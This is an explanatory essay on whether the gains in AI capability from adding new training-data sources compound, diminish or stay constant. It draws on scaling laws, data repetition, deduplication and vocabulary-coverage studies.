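# Do returns to AI capability from additional training data compound over time?

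## What would it mean for returns to training data to compound?

Under the hypothesis that returns to training data compound, each new data source adds more capability to an artificial intelligence (AI) model than the one before it, because the model combines the new data with everything it has already trained on. A data source here means a body of training data of one kind or origin, such as code, web text, images or expert demonstrations. The alternatives are constant returns, where each source adds about as much as the last, and diminishing returns, where each adds less.

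People who forecast AI care about the answer because developers have used much of the public text on the internet and are turning to other kinds of data. If returns compound, progress should speed up as developers add new kinds of data, but if they diminish, it slows unless something else makes up the difference. The stakes may be large. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* used small training experiments to estimate gains in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and credited better data with a 12.0-fold gain (the same capability for a twelfth of the computation) and better models with a 3.7-fold gain.

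The hypothesis has some historical support. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* links each milestone in the field to the first large-scale use of a new data source: ImageNet (a public collection of labelled photographs), then the web, then human feedback, then "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers, which can check a model's output automatically. Even if this history is right, it shows only that new sources matter. It doesn't show whether verifiers were worth more than the web, or whether they were worth more because the web came first. Answering those questions requires some definitions.

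### Training, loss and benchmarks

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short fragments of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. In pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most data, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the true next token more probable. The prediction loss measures the error in these predictions. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and 3 bits when p is one eighth. Researchers average this loss over text that the model did not train on. Some of the loss can never be removed, because text is not fully predictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, is the part that more data or a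 larger model could remove.

Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model. Developers may train it further on a chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The rewards can be based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In RL, the developer supplies tasks and a way of marking them, and the model generates most of the text it learns from. Such a set of tasks still counts as a data source here, since a developer can add it or leave it out.

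Benchmarks are standard tests used as a proxy for capability. Leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that many benchmarks are out of date, cover few tasks, or have leaked, so models trained on questions they were later tested on.

There is less agreement on what one unit of data is. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, propose five levels: the token, the record (one observation or labelled example), the dataset, the corpus (a collection of datasets) and the stream (a continuous feed). They also stress that a dataset's value depends on what its buyer already holds. A developer who already has a copy of Wikipedia gains nothing from a second one. A definition of returns to data therefore can't give each source a fixed value and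 add the values up.

### Two sources

The remedy is to give values to sets of sources. Let S be the set of sources in a model's training data, and let V(S) be the capability of the model that results, with the model's size, the training method and the computing budget held fixed. Count capability in points above an untrained model, so that V of the empty set is zero. The marginal return of a new source x is then the difference it makes to what is already there:

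V(S with x) − V(S)

Suppose that code alone is worth 10 points and mathematics alone is worth 10. Everything turns on what the two are worth together.

| V(code) | V(mathematics) | V(both) | Gain from adding mathematics to code | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 7 | Substitutes |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Independent |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 14 | Complements |

In the substitutes row, 3 points of the gain from mathematics are redundant because the model could already get them from code, perhaps by learning to follow a rule exactly through many steps. In the complements row, the pair yields 4 points that neither source yields alone, maybe because the model can now write programs that carry out the mathematics. The interaction between the two sources is the gain from the pair minus the sum of the gains from each source alone (−3, 0 or +4). *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang,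 Wang and Li, 2026) defines the same quantity for pairs of individual training examples.

V(both) could also be 8, lower than the value of either source alone. This is called interference. *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020) gives a simple example, in which companies' records are used to estimate total traffic activity over a day. One company's records cover day and night and track the total well. A second company reports only at night. Pooling the two makes the estimate worse, because the second company's missing daytime reports shrink the apparent gap between day and night.

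Real training data seems to contain both redundant and complementary examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on selections from a pool of 50,000 instruction examples, sorted into eight skill domains such as mathematics, code and dialogue. Examples from the same domain tended to be redundant with each other, while examples from different domains tended to be complements. These models had already been trained on a large amount of text, so the results apply only loosely to pretraining. The experiments are also evidence against the paper's theoretical assumption that adding data never hurts. On the main model, a well-chosen 1,000 examples reduced held-out loss more than the full 50,000 did (0.694 versus 0.548 on the paper's scale).

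### How the yardstick can create complements

The way V combines results from many tasks into a single number can make two data sources complements even if the model learns nothing extra from combining them. Suppose a model's score is the weaker of its coding and mathematics results, and each source helps only with its own subject. Code or mathematics data alone then gives a score of 0, and the two together give 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every task on its own shows only substitution, a plain weighted average of the tasks does too. They used a plain average in their experiments for this reason, so the complementarity they report must come from the training itself.

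The choice of scale can also change whether two sources look like complements or substitutes. Squaring every score in the substitutes row of the table keeps the ranking of models the same but turns 10, 10 and 17 into 100, 100 and 289. Since 289 exceeds 200, the sum of the first two scores, the sources now look like complements. Taking square roots likewise makes the complements row look like substitutes. Both results are valid because whether two sources are complements depends on the scale as well as the sources, so a claim of compounding means little without a stated scale.

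Percentage scores are an awkward measure of compounding because they cannot exceed 100. If successive sources added 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 points, the total would be 90, and a sixth source on the same pattern would have to raise the score to 120. Gains on a capped test must eventually fall, however good the data is. Compute efficiency has no such limit, but it can make independent gains look like compounding. Suppose that code doubles a model's efficiency and mathematics doubles it again. Efficiency goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so the gains are 1 and then 2, which looks like compounding even though each source would have doubled efficiency without the other. It therefore seems better to count efficiency gains in doublings (that is, to take logarithms), which shows the two sources as independent.

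### From a pair to a sequence

Returns to training data compound if each source a developer adds raises V by more than the previous source did. A complementary pair of sources doesn't establish this, because the gains must keep rising with every later source.

| Pattern | V after 1, 2, 3 and 4 sources | Gain from each source |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes throughout | 10, 17, 22, 25 | 10, 7, 5, 3 |
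| One strong pair | 10, 24, 36, 46 | 10, 14, 12, 10 |
| Steady complements | 10, 24, 38, 52 | 10, 14, 14, 14 |
| Compounding | 10, 24, 42, 64 | 10, 14, 18, 22 |

Code and mathematics are complements in the last three rows, but returns compound in only one of them. In the "steady complements" row, every source after the first adds 14 points when combined with the earlier sources and 10 alone. An experiment at any step would therefore find complementarity, yet returns per source would still be flat. For returns to compound, the bonus from combination has to keep growing, which might happen if each new source complemented more of the existing sources than the last one did. Because real measurements are noisy, most people who claim that returns compound would be satisfied with a rising trend over many sources.

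The order in which developers add data also matters, because they tend to take the richest and cheapest data first. Suppose a third source, such as a set of laboratory notebooks, is worth 3 points alone and 6 points to a model already trained on code and mathematics. The earlier data doubles its value, but it still adds less than the 14 points that mathematics added, so the sequence shows diminishing returns. A source can therefore be worth more to a model that has seen more data even when later sources are worth less than earlier ones. Forecasts need the stronger claim that later sources are worth more.

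A source of ten trillion tokens will probably improve a model more than one of ten million, whatever data the model was trained on first, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of data fixed or divide the improvement by it. Token counts are a crude correction, though, because the choice of data also matters. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet with every class equally represented, and found that small, well-chosen subsets beat large, badly chosen ones at every computing budget they tried.

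Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes data quantity (more of what the developer already has), data quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and data coverage (knowledge and skills absent so far). The compounding hypothesis is mainly about coverage, but most of the established evidence on returns to data concerns quantity.

Mathematicians have a name for the opposite of complementarity. A function f of sets is submodular if, whenever a set X sits inside a larger set Y and s belongs to neither,

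f(X with s) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with s) − f(Y)

That is, s never adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one. Bilmes and colleagues prove that the standard scaling laws, the formulas researchers fit to predict loss from the amount of training data, all have this property when read as functions of a dataset. So does a variant that counts each domain of data separately. A forecaster who extrapolates with one of these formulas has therefore already assumed diminishing returns. Fitting the formula to more data could not show that two domains strengthen each other, because it has no term for that. Some newer formulas do have one. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) includes a term for each pair of domains, which is zero if either domain is missing and can be negative.

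The shape of the true curve across many sources is unsettled. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe three candidates: diminishing returns, returns that hold steady or increase with quality, and an inverted U in which contamination or overuse eventually makes additional data harmful. They add that evidence becomes sparse beyond roughly 15 trillion tokens of public internet text.

### What people mean by "compound"

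Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "compound", which usually brings compound interest to mind. With compound interest, the rate of return stays the same as the balance grows. An account at 5% pays five pence a year on every pound, whether it is the first or the thousandth. The balance grows faster each year because the interest is added to the principal and earns interest itself.

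The equivalent in AI is a feedback loop in which a more capable model helps produce or select the data that trains its successor. Such a loop can run on constant returns per unit of data, or even on falling returns if the model's output of useful data grows quickly enough. The Forethought essay is about a loop like this, in which AI systems improve their own software. Its author accepts that data shortages would slow every step, but argues that the steps would still get shorter. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6 months and a shortage makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 9 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. This argument doesn't require the tenth data source to be worth more than the ninth, so evidence against compounding per source would not refute it.

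A steady exponential trend is also different from compounding returns, and confusing the two is probably the most common error. If a model's capability is proportional to the square root of its training data, returns diminish, but capability still doubles every year when developers quadruple the data annually.

| Year | Data | Capability | Gain over the year | Gain per unit of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
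| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

Capability doubles every year, so someone who saw only the third column might say that progress was compounding, as interest does. But each new unit of data adds half as much capability as a unit did the year before, and the trend continues only because developers use four times as much data each year. We can't tell from constant percentage growth over time whether returns per unit of data are rising unless we also know how fast the data grew. Here, growth would slow at once if the data supply stopped quadrupling. If rising returns per source had produced the same curve, growth could continue with much less new data.

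Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* argues against people who treat diminishing returns as a discovery that dooms AI. It observes that returns to data have diminished from the beginning and that progress continued anyway, much as it did in computing: "The returns diminished, but Moore's law kept lawing." That seems right, but if past progress is compatible with diminishing returns, it is weak evidence for compounding ones.

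### What the hypothesis assumes

The gain from a new data source equals what the source would contribute alone, minus what the model could already learn from its other sources, plus what the combination makes possible, minus any harm or expense the combination causes. Returns compound only if this total rises from one source to the next, which in practice requires four premises to hold.

1. *New sources are not mostly redundant.* A new source has to contain a good deal that the old ones don't, and this has to stay true as the collection grows. It gets harder with time, since a model that has read most of the web has met at least a summary of nearly everything.

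2. *Transfer is positive.* Transfer is the effect of training on one source on performance at tasks drawn from another. Training on code must help, or at least not harm, a model's mathematics, law and chemistry. Interference anywhere in the collection comes straight off the total.

3. *Models do combine what they learn.* Complementary information can sit side by side in a model without the model ever joining it. If one source records that a compound blocks a certain enzyme and another that a disease depends on the enzyme, the bonus arrives only when the model connects the two. Otherwise the developer has paid for two facts and got two facts.

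4. *The cost of combining does not outrun the benefit.* With a fixed training budget, every token of a new source displaces a token of an old one, and a model of fixed size has only so much room. Zhang and colleagues ran into both limits on a small scale. They compared a mixture of domains chosen to exploit complementarity with an even split across domains. The chosen mixture had no advantage when the trainable add-on to the model was at its smallest, and its lead grew as they enlarged the add-on. Nor did it help when they selected 500 examples or fewer, which left too little from each of the eight domains for any to benefit the others.

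## Does more data of the same kind always help less?

The simplest and best-understood case is adding more text of a kind the model already trains on. Each extra token then lowers prediction loss by less than the one before, but gains in the tasks the model can finish can speed up, hold steady or slow down.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final losses with a formula that people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with its help:

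L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

- E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor.
- A/N^a is the cost of having too small a model. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the cost of having trained on too little text. It shrinks as the data grows, at a rate set by the data exponent b.

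The second and third terms together are the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate b at 0.28, so doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, a cut of about 18%. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data.

Each doubling of the data cuts the term by the same 18%, but the term is smaller each time, and each doubling takes twice as many new tokens as the one before. The reduction from a single extra token therefore falls much faster than the term itself. It is proportional to 1/D^1.28, so after the data doubles, the next token reduces the term by only 41% as much as before.

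The figure of 0.28 is probably too low for the original runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of them from a published chart, refitted the formula and got 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives 0.28. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the same formula to two newer sets of runs and got values from 0.24 to 0.36, depending on which runs they included.

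| Data exponent | Fitted by | Cut in the data term from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Videau and colleagues (lowest fit) | 15% | 18 times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 18% | 12 times |
| 0.366 | Besiroglu and colleagues | 22% | 6.6 times |

These differences matter a lot to anyone paying for data, but returns diminish in every row, as they would for any positive exponent. The exponent also changes with the mix of data in the training set.

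To get a sense of scale, take the Chinchilla model itself, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu's constants, its predicted loss is 1.97 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), made up of 1.82 for the floor, 0.08 for model size and 0.075 for data. Another 1.4 trillion tokens of the same kind would take off 0.017, which is less than 1% of the total. (This stretches the formula a little, since none of the fitted runs used more than 500 billion tokens.)

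Small changes in loss can still matter. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but it was a quarter of the size and trained on far more text. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Gopher had too little training data for its size, and the return on more text was large even though it was diminishing.

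### Model size and data

The Chinchilla law models loss as a sum of separate terms for model size and data, so it implies that extra text lowers the loss of a small model as much as that of a large one. Videau and colleagues tested this without assuming any formula, by estimating slopes from a grid of 404 earlier runs. The benefit of an extra token fell roughly as 1/D^1.3, where D is the number of training tokens, which is close to what the law predicts. But the benefit also depended on model size. Increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, so the two are complements in the same sense as code and mathematics might be.

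They therefore raised the sum of the two costs to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is 1, the new formula is the same as the old law. On the two main grids, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. For runs much larger than any in the fit, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on one grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. On Hoffmann's original measurements, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula did no better than the old one. The interaction seems real, but its strength varies from one set of runs to another.

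Complementarity between data and model size is sometimes a reason to expect faster progress, since a larger model gets more out of each new token. But it doesn't support the compounding hypothesis, which is about complementarity between different sources of data.

The new formula also makes the data exponent harder to interpret. With a model of unlimited size, the loss above the floor falls as D to the power −bk, and Videau's fits put bk between about 0.15 and 0.20. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) got 0.126 with a version of the same formula. Part of the gap between these numbers and 0.28 arises because the newer fits also have lower floors (on one grid E dropped from 0.45 to 0.03), so they count more of the loss as reducible and have it shrink more slowly. Videau and colleagues say that their runs can't separate a low floor from a slowly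 shrinking term, because none is big enough for the loss to level off. The amount of loss left to remove is therefore less certain than how fast total loss has fallen with data so far.

### Why the curve bends

The most intuitive explanation is that a model learns common patterns first and rare ones later. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this into a short derivation. They suppose that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a fact, or a procedure such as adding two numbers. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and needs to see some minimum number of examples to learn it. The steps are then:

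1. Rank the pieces from the most useful to the least. The share of text that calls on piece number k falls as 1/k^(α+1), for some positive number α.
2. A training set of D examples contains enough examples of roughly the first n pieces, where n grows as D^(1/(α+1)).
3. The loss that remains comes from text that calls on the pieces the model still lacks, and this falls as 1/n^α.
4. Putting the second and third steps together, the reducible loss falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

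If α is 0.4, the data exponent is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The hundredth piece then appears about 630 times less often than the first, so a model needs about 630 times as much text to learn it. The piece then helps on only a tiny share of text. Learning twice as many pieces takes 2.6 times the data and removes about a quarter of the remaining loss.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this structure from 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed the rule with α set to 0.4. A small network's overall loss fell as a smooth power law, while its loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. They also found tentative signs that skills in real language models have roughly the right frequencies.

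The model doesn't fit all the evidence. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that if the frequency of the k-th skill falls as 1/k, a common pattern in language, the predicted exponent for model size is zero, which clearly disagrees with observation. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which artificial data with no such structure, including random walks on a network, produced power laws.

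A small experiment fits the idea that common patterns come first. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a one-layer model on random subsets of a collection of news articles. A subset of about 3% had almost the same word frequencies as the whole collection. Training on about 30% of the articles gave roughly 90% of the accuracy of training on all of them. The model was tiny, though, with 2.4 million trainable parameters.

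A second explanation starts from the text and makes no assumptions about skills. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby argued in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001) that the information a sequence's past carries about its future grows more slowly than the length of that past. A text twice as long holds less than twice as much information useful for predicting what comes next, because some of the second half repeats what a reader could have learned from the first.

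*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects this kind of slow growth to the scaling law. It splits the total unpredictability of a text into two parts. One is permanent and grows in proportion to the text's length. The other comes from not yet knowing the text's patterns, and a model can remove it by learning them. Estimates from text collections of up to a billion words suggest that this learnable part grows as length D to the power 0.8, so ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as much to learn. The learnable part per token then shrinks as 1/D^0.2, which is a scaling law with a data exponent of 0.2.

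Dębowski illustrates this with an imaginary text in which every token states one numbered fact, such as "fact 17 is true". Popular facts come up repeatedly, and only the first mention of a fact adds information, so as the text gets longer, a growing share of it is repetition.

Cagnetta and colleagues offer a third derivation, in which the limit is how far back in a text a model can use words. Words far apart are only weakly related, and a weak relation is hard to tell from chance without a lot of data. With more text, the model can use more distant words, but those words help less. Their formula has no adjustable constants and predicts the data exponent from how quickly the relation between words weakens with distance and how quickly longer context stops helping, both measured in the text collection. It matched the measured exponents well for small models trained on machine-written children's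 stories and on Wikipedia articles, but nobody knows yet whether it works for training sets of trillions of tokens.

The three explanations may be different descriptions of the same thing, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one. In all three, the diminishing returns come mostly from the text. If that's right, better hardware or a cleverer training method won't make the returns constant, although choosing the text more carefully might make them shrink more slowly. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sorscher and others, who beat the power law in theory and in practice by selecting which examples to train on.

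### When fresh text runs short

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. One pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. They described the decline after that with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

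effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs and R* is a constant that controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* were 10, the second epoch would be worth about 95% as much as the same amount of new text, and the tenth about 43%. However many times the text was repeated, all the epochs together, including the first, would be worth no more than 11 times the original text.

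Repeated text can make a model worse, although in this formula it is at worst useless. For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Repeats kept reducing the data term, but they also caused overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training text at the expense of general patterns. The loss added by overfitting grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. Past some point, another epoch raised the total loss.

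For 500 million unique tokens and one particular computing budget, the best choice under the original Chinchilla law is to train a model with 700 million parameters for 10 epochs. Under Lovelace's formula, it is to train a model with 2.2 billion parameters for 3 epochs. When both were trained, the larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4. A perplexity of 20 means the next token was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's parameters small, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

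Huang and colleagues, by contrast, report no overfitting from repeats. But they stopped at four epochs, and their models had at least 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, while Lovelace's test cases had about one or fewer. For a model with 134 million parameters, Huang's team found that four epochs on the same data helped as much as 3.0 to 3.9 epochs of new data. So a few repeats of a large dataset seem to be almost as good as new text, though repeating a small dataset many times can make the model worse than if training had stopped.

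Accidental repetition can also harm a model. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, kept 90% of each training set fresh and filled the other 10% with copies of a smaller pool of documents. Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool thousands of times did little harm. The damage peaked in between, at roughly 155 copies for their largest model (344 million parameters).

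At the peak, loss was between 1% and 4% higher than without any repeats. The worst run of the largest model only matched a run without repeats that used about 67% of the computation, so about a third of its computation was wasted. The 67% figure is approximate because the curve behind it rests on six runs. The scaling law is shallow, so making up for even a small rise in loss takes a lot of extra computation.

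### How the answer depends on the measure

The same thing happens with tasks as with loss. Suppose a task has several steps and the model has to get every step right. The model gets 90% of steps right at first, and its chance of a mistake at each step halves whenever its training data grows 12-fold, as the data term does with an exponent of 0.28.

| Data | Steps it gets right | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task it finishes half the time |
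|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.12 | 6.6 steps |
| 12 | 95% | 0.36 | 13.5 steps |
| 144 | 97.5% | 0.60 | 27 steps |
| 1,728 | 98.75% | 0.78 | 55 steps |

Every column describes the same four models. In the second column, returns diminish, with each 12-fold increase in data adding half as many percentage points as the one before. In the third, the first two increases add about 0.24 each and the next adds less. In the fourth, the gain doubles each time, from 7 extra steps to 14 to 28.

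Despite the steady doubling, returns per token diminish, as in the earlier example where capability followed the square root of the data. Task length grows only as D^0.28. Between the first two rows, each new unit of data added about 0.63 steps, and between the last two, each added less than 0.02.

If a developer's training data tripled every year, task length in this example would grow by 36% a year and double about every two and a quarter years. Measured task lengths have doubled much faster, so more of the same data can't be the whole explanation. Fresh text alone also can't sustain the tripling for long. Huang and colleagues note that the supply of web text grows far more slowly than the computation used in pretraining.

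The example generously assumes that mistakes per step fall in line with the data term, which nobody has shown. Mistakes may also have a floor. If the model always got 1% of steps wrong, for example because the instructions were ambiguous, it would have less than a 50% chance of finishing any task longer than about 69 steps, however much data it had. On the other hand, real models can sometimes notice a mistake and go back. A model that caught half of its mistakes at every level of training would manage tasks about twice as long in every row, so the growth from row to row would stay about the same.

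### Are sudden jumps real?

The example is also relevant to an older dispute over "emergent abilities." Around 2022, researchers reported that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, which suggested that returns to scale could rise sharply without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly right answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps they examined turned into smooth improvement.

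If we extend the table backwards to models that get 60% and 80% of steps right, success on the 20-step task goes from 0.00004 to 0.01, 0.12, 0.36 and then 0.60. On a chart, this looks like a flat line followed by a sudden climb, even though mistakes per step halved each time.

But some jumps seem to be real. Loss on a single token is a continuous measure, so it would improve smoothly if all-or-nothing scoring were the whole explanation. Michaud and colleagues tracked this loss across a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For most tokens, the loss improved at several different model sizes, but for some it dropped abruptly at one size.

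Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several, including the appearance of induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and continue it in the same way. They emerge together with a jump in the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Researchers found these structures inside the network, so they can't be an artifact of the chosen test score.

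A jump on a benchmark may come from the scoring, from a real change in the model, or from both. A score that gives credit for each step would help distinguish these causes, so test designers have good reason to report one.

Even a real jump is weak evidence against diminishing returns overall. In Michaud's model, more text about a particular skill helps very little until the AI has seen enough examples, then helps a great deal, and then adds almost nothing. Averaging over hundreds of skills learned at different times, as in the puzzle experiment, gives the usual smooth curve.

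The timing of each jump depends on how common the skill is in the training data. A skill needed on one web page in a million might be needed on every page of a specialist collection, so a model could learn it from far less of that text. The scaling law can't represent this, because D is only a count of tokens and the law assumes that each new token is drawn from the same mixture as the last.

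## How much of a new data source is already covered by the old ones?

The scaling law assumes that added text comes from the same mixture as the existing text, but a developer can add text from a different mixture. How much the new text adds then depends on how much of it the model could have learned from the sources it already has. Researchers measure this overlap in wording, in the words and facts a text covers, and in the information it carries about an answer. Overlap in wording is the easiest to count, but only the information measure allows two sources to contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

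### Overlap in wording

Much open training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Snapshots often contain the same pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) began with about 36 trillion tokens of lightly filtered English text from 96 snapshots. Removing near-copies across all the snapshots left 4 trillion tokens.

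How much text is removed depends on what counts as a copy. For the language model K2-V2, removing exact copies eliminated only 17% of 48.8 billion documents (*K2-V2*, 2025). In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing near-copies reduced another collection from 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and then removing documents with nearly the same meaning left 6.4 billion, a total cut of 72%.

What counts as already covered may also change as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compares the parameter changes that a text and a reworded version of it cause during training. The two changes are more alike in more capable models, so training on the reworded version comes closer to repeating the original. This works against compounding, because the same source would add less to a better model. But the comparison covers only texts that share a meaning, and a better model might still learn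 more from text with new content.

Repeated crawls of the same part of the web tend to bring in a smaller share of new text each time. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites. In the February 2013 crawl, 92.4% of the tokens from web pages belonged to texts that no earlier crawl had captured. By June 2025 the share was 40.5%. For PDF files it fell from 49.4% to 8.3%. Changes in which pages the crawler reached may explain part of the fall. The last crawl still added 4.7 billion new tokens.

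Other parts of the web turn over faster. For *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) crawled websites in seven South Slavic languages two to three years after an earlier crawl, and 82% of the texts they collected were new. But new texts don't always add new content. News was the main genre throughout, and five topics, such as sport and politics, accounted for about 60% of the news texts in each language. Machine-generated and other low-quality sites also supplied a much larger share than in the earlier crawl.

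A source chosen to be different overlaps less with existing data. Idahl and colleagues found no likely near-copy of 88% of their German documents in three other large German collections. Their German text also contains 87.6 billion tokens of academic research, while two of those collections, which together are about five times as large, contain 64.9 billion. However, the near-copy check detects only shared wording, so a lecture on photosynthesis counts as new even if the other collections already explain photosynthesis many times.

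The share of a source that is new can overstate how much the source adds, because text that appears nowhere else may be of low quality. When Penedo and colleagues removed copies from a 2013 web snapshot, a tenth of the text remained. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the discarded text. The remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. K2-V2's developers treat copies as a rough sign of quality and gave the most heavily copied documents ten times the normal weight in training.

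### Words and facts

Another way to measure coverage is to count the distinct words in a text. As a text gets longer, its vocabulary grows more slowly than its length, a pattern that linguists call Heaps' law:

vocabulary = K × N^β

N is the number of words in the text, and K and β are constants. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical range for β. Suppose β is 0.5, K is 50, and a developer adds sources of a million words each, all drawn from similar text.

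| Sources so far | Distinct words so far | New words from the latest source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 70,700 | 20,700 |
| 3 | 86,600 | 15,900 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 13,400 |
| 10 | 158,100 | 8,100 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 2,500 |

The second source adds less than half as many new words as the first, and the hundredth adds a twentieth as many. Real vocabularies may level off even sooner. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts from about 100,000 to a billion words, in which β, the exponent in Heaps' law for vocabulary growth, never rose with length in any language. In *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016), β falls as the collection grows.

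This kind of growth appears wherever a few items are common and many are rare. Researchers have found it, for example, in the chemical fragments in databases of molecules. Facts probably behave the same way, as in Dębowski's imaginary text of numbered facts, but they are harder to count.

*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a large body of medical text from a single source, which mentions 61.8% of the diseases in one standard test and 36.1% of those in another. On the first test, models trained on this text scored between 0.82 and 0.87 out of 1 at spotting the names of diseases that the text mentions, and between 0.44 and 0.47 for diseases that it doesn't. Some of that gap may arise because the missing diseases are rarer and harder to recognise. Still, a second source that covered the missing diseases could be more useful than a lot of extra text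 from the first.

Word coverage is a poor guide to capability once nearly every word is covered. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different web collection. All three collections contained at least 99.98% of the vocabulary in a test of school science questions, yet the models scored 60.8%, 70.2% and 73.7%. Models scored higher when their collection used words in proportions closer to the test's. A model needs enough examples of the right words in the right contexts, which a count of distinct words doesn't measure.

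### Why coverage alone can't compound

Suppose that a model's capability is the number of distinct facts its sources contain. A new source then adds only the facts that no earlier source contains. Adding another source beforehand can reduce this gain but never increase it, because covering a fact twice adds nothing. Capability is therefore submodular, as defined earlier, whatever the sources are. The same holds if some facts are worth more than others.

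If each source contains a random 30% of the facts in a field, the first adds 30 percentage points of coverage. The second adds 30% of the remaining 70, which is 21, and the next two add 14.7 and 10.3. Two sources together cover the sum of what each covers alone, minus their overlap. They can at best match that sum, when they don't overlap, so they can't be complements.

A later source can still add more than an earlier one if it is bigger or more distinctive. But it would have added at least as much if the developer had used it first, so if only coverage matters, rising gains just mean that the developer started with the weaker sources.

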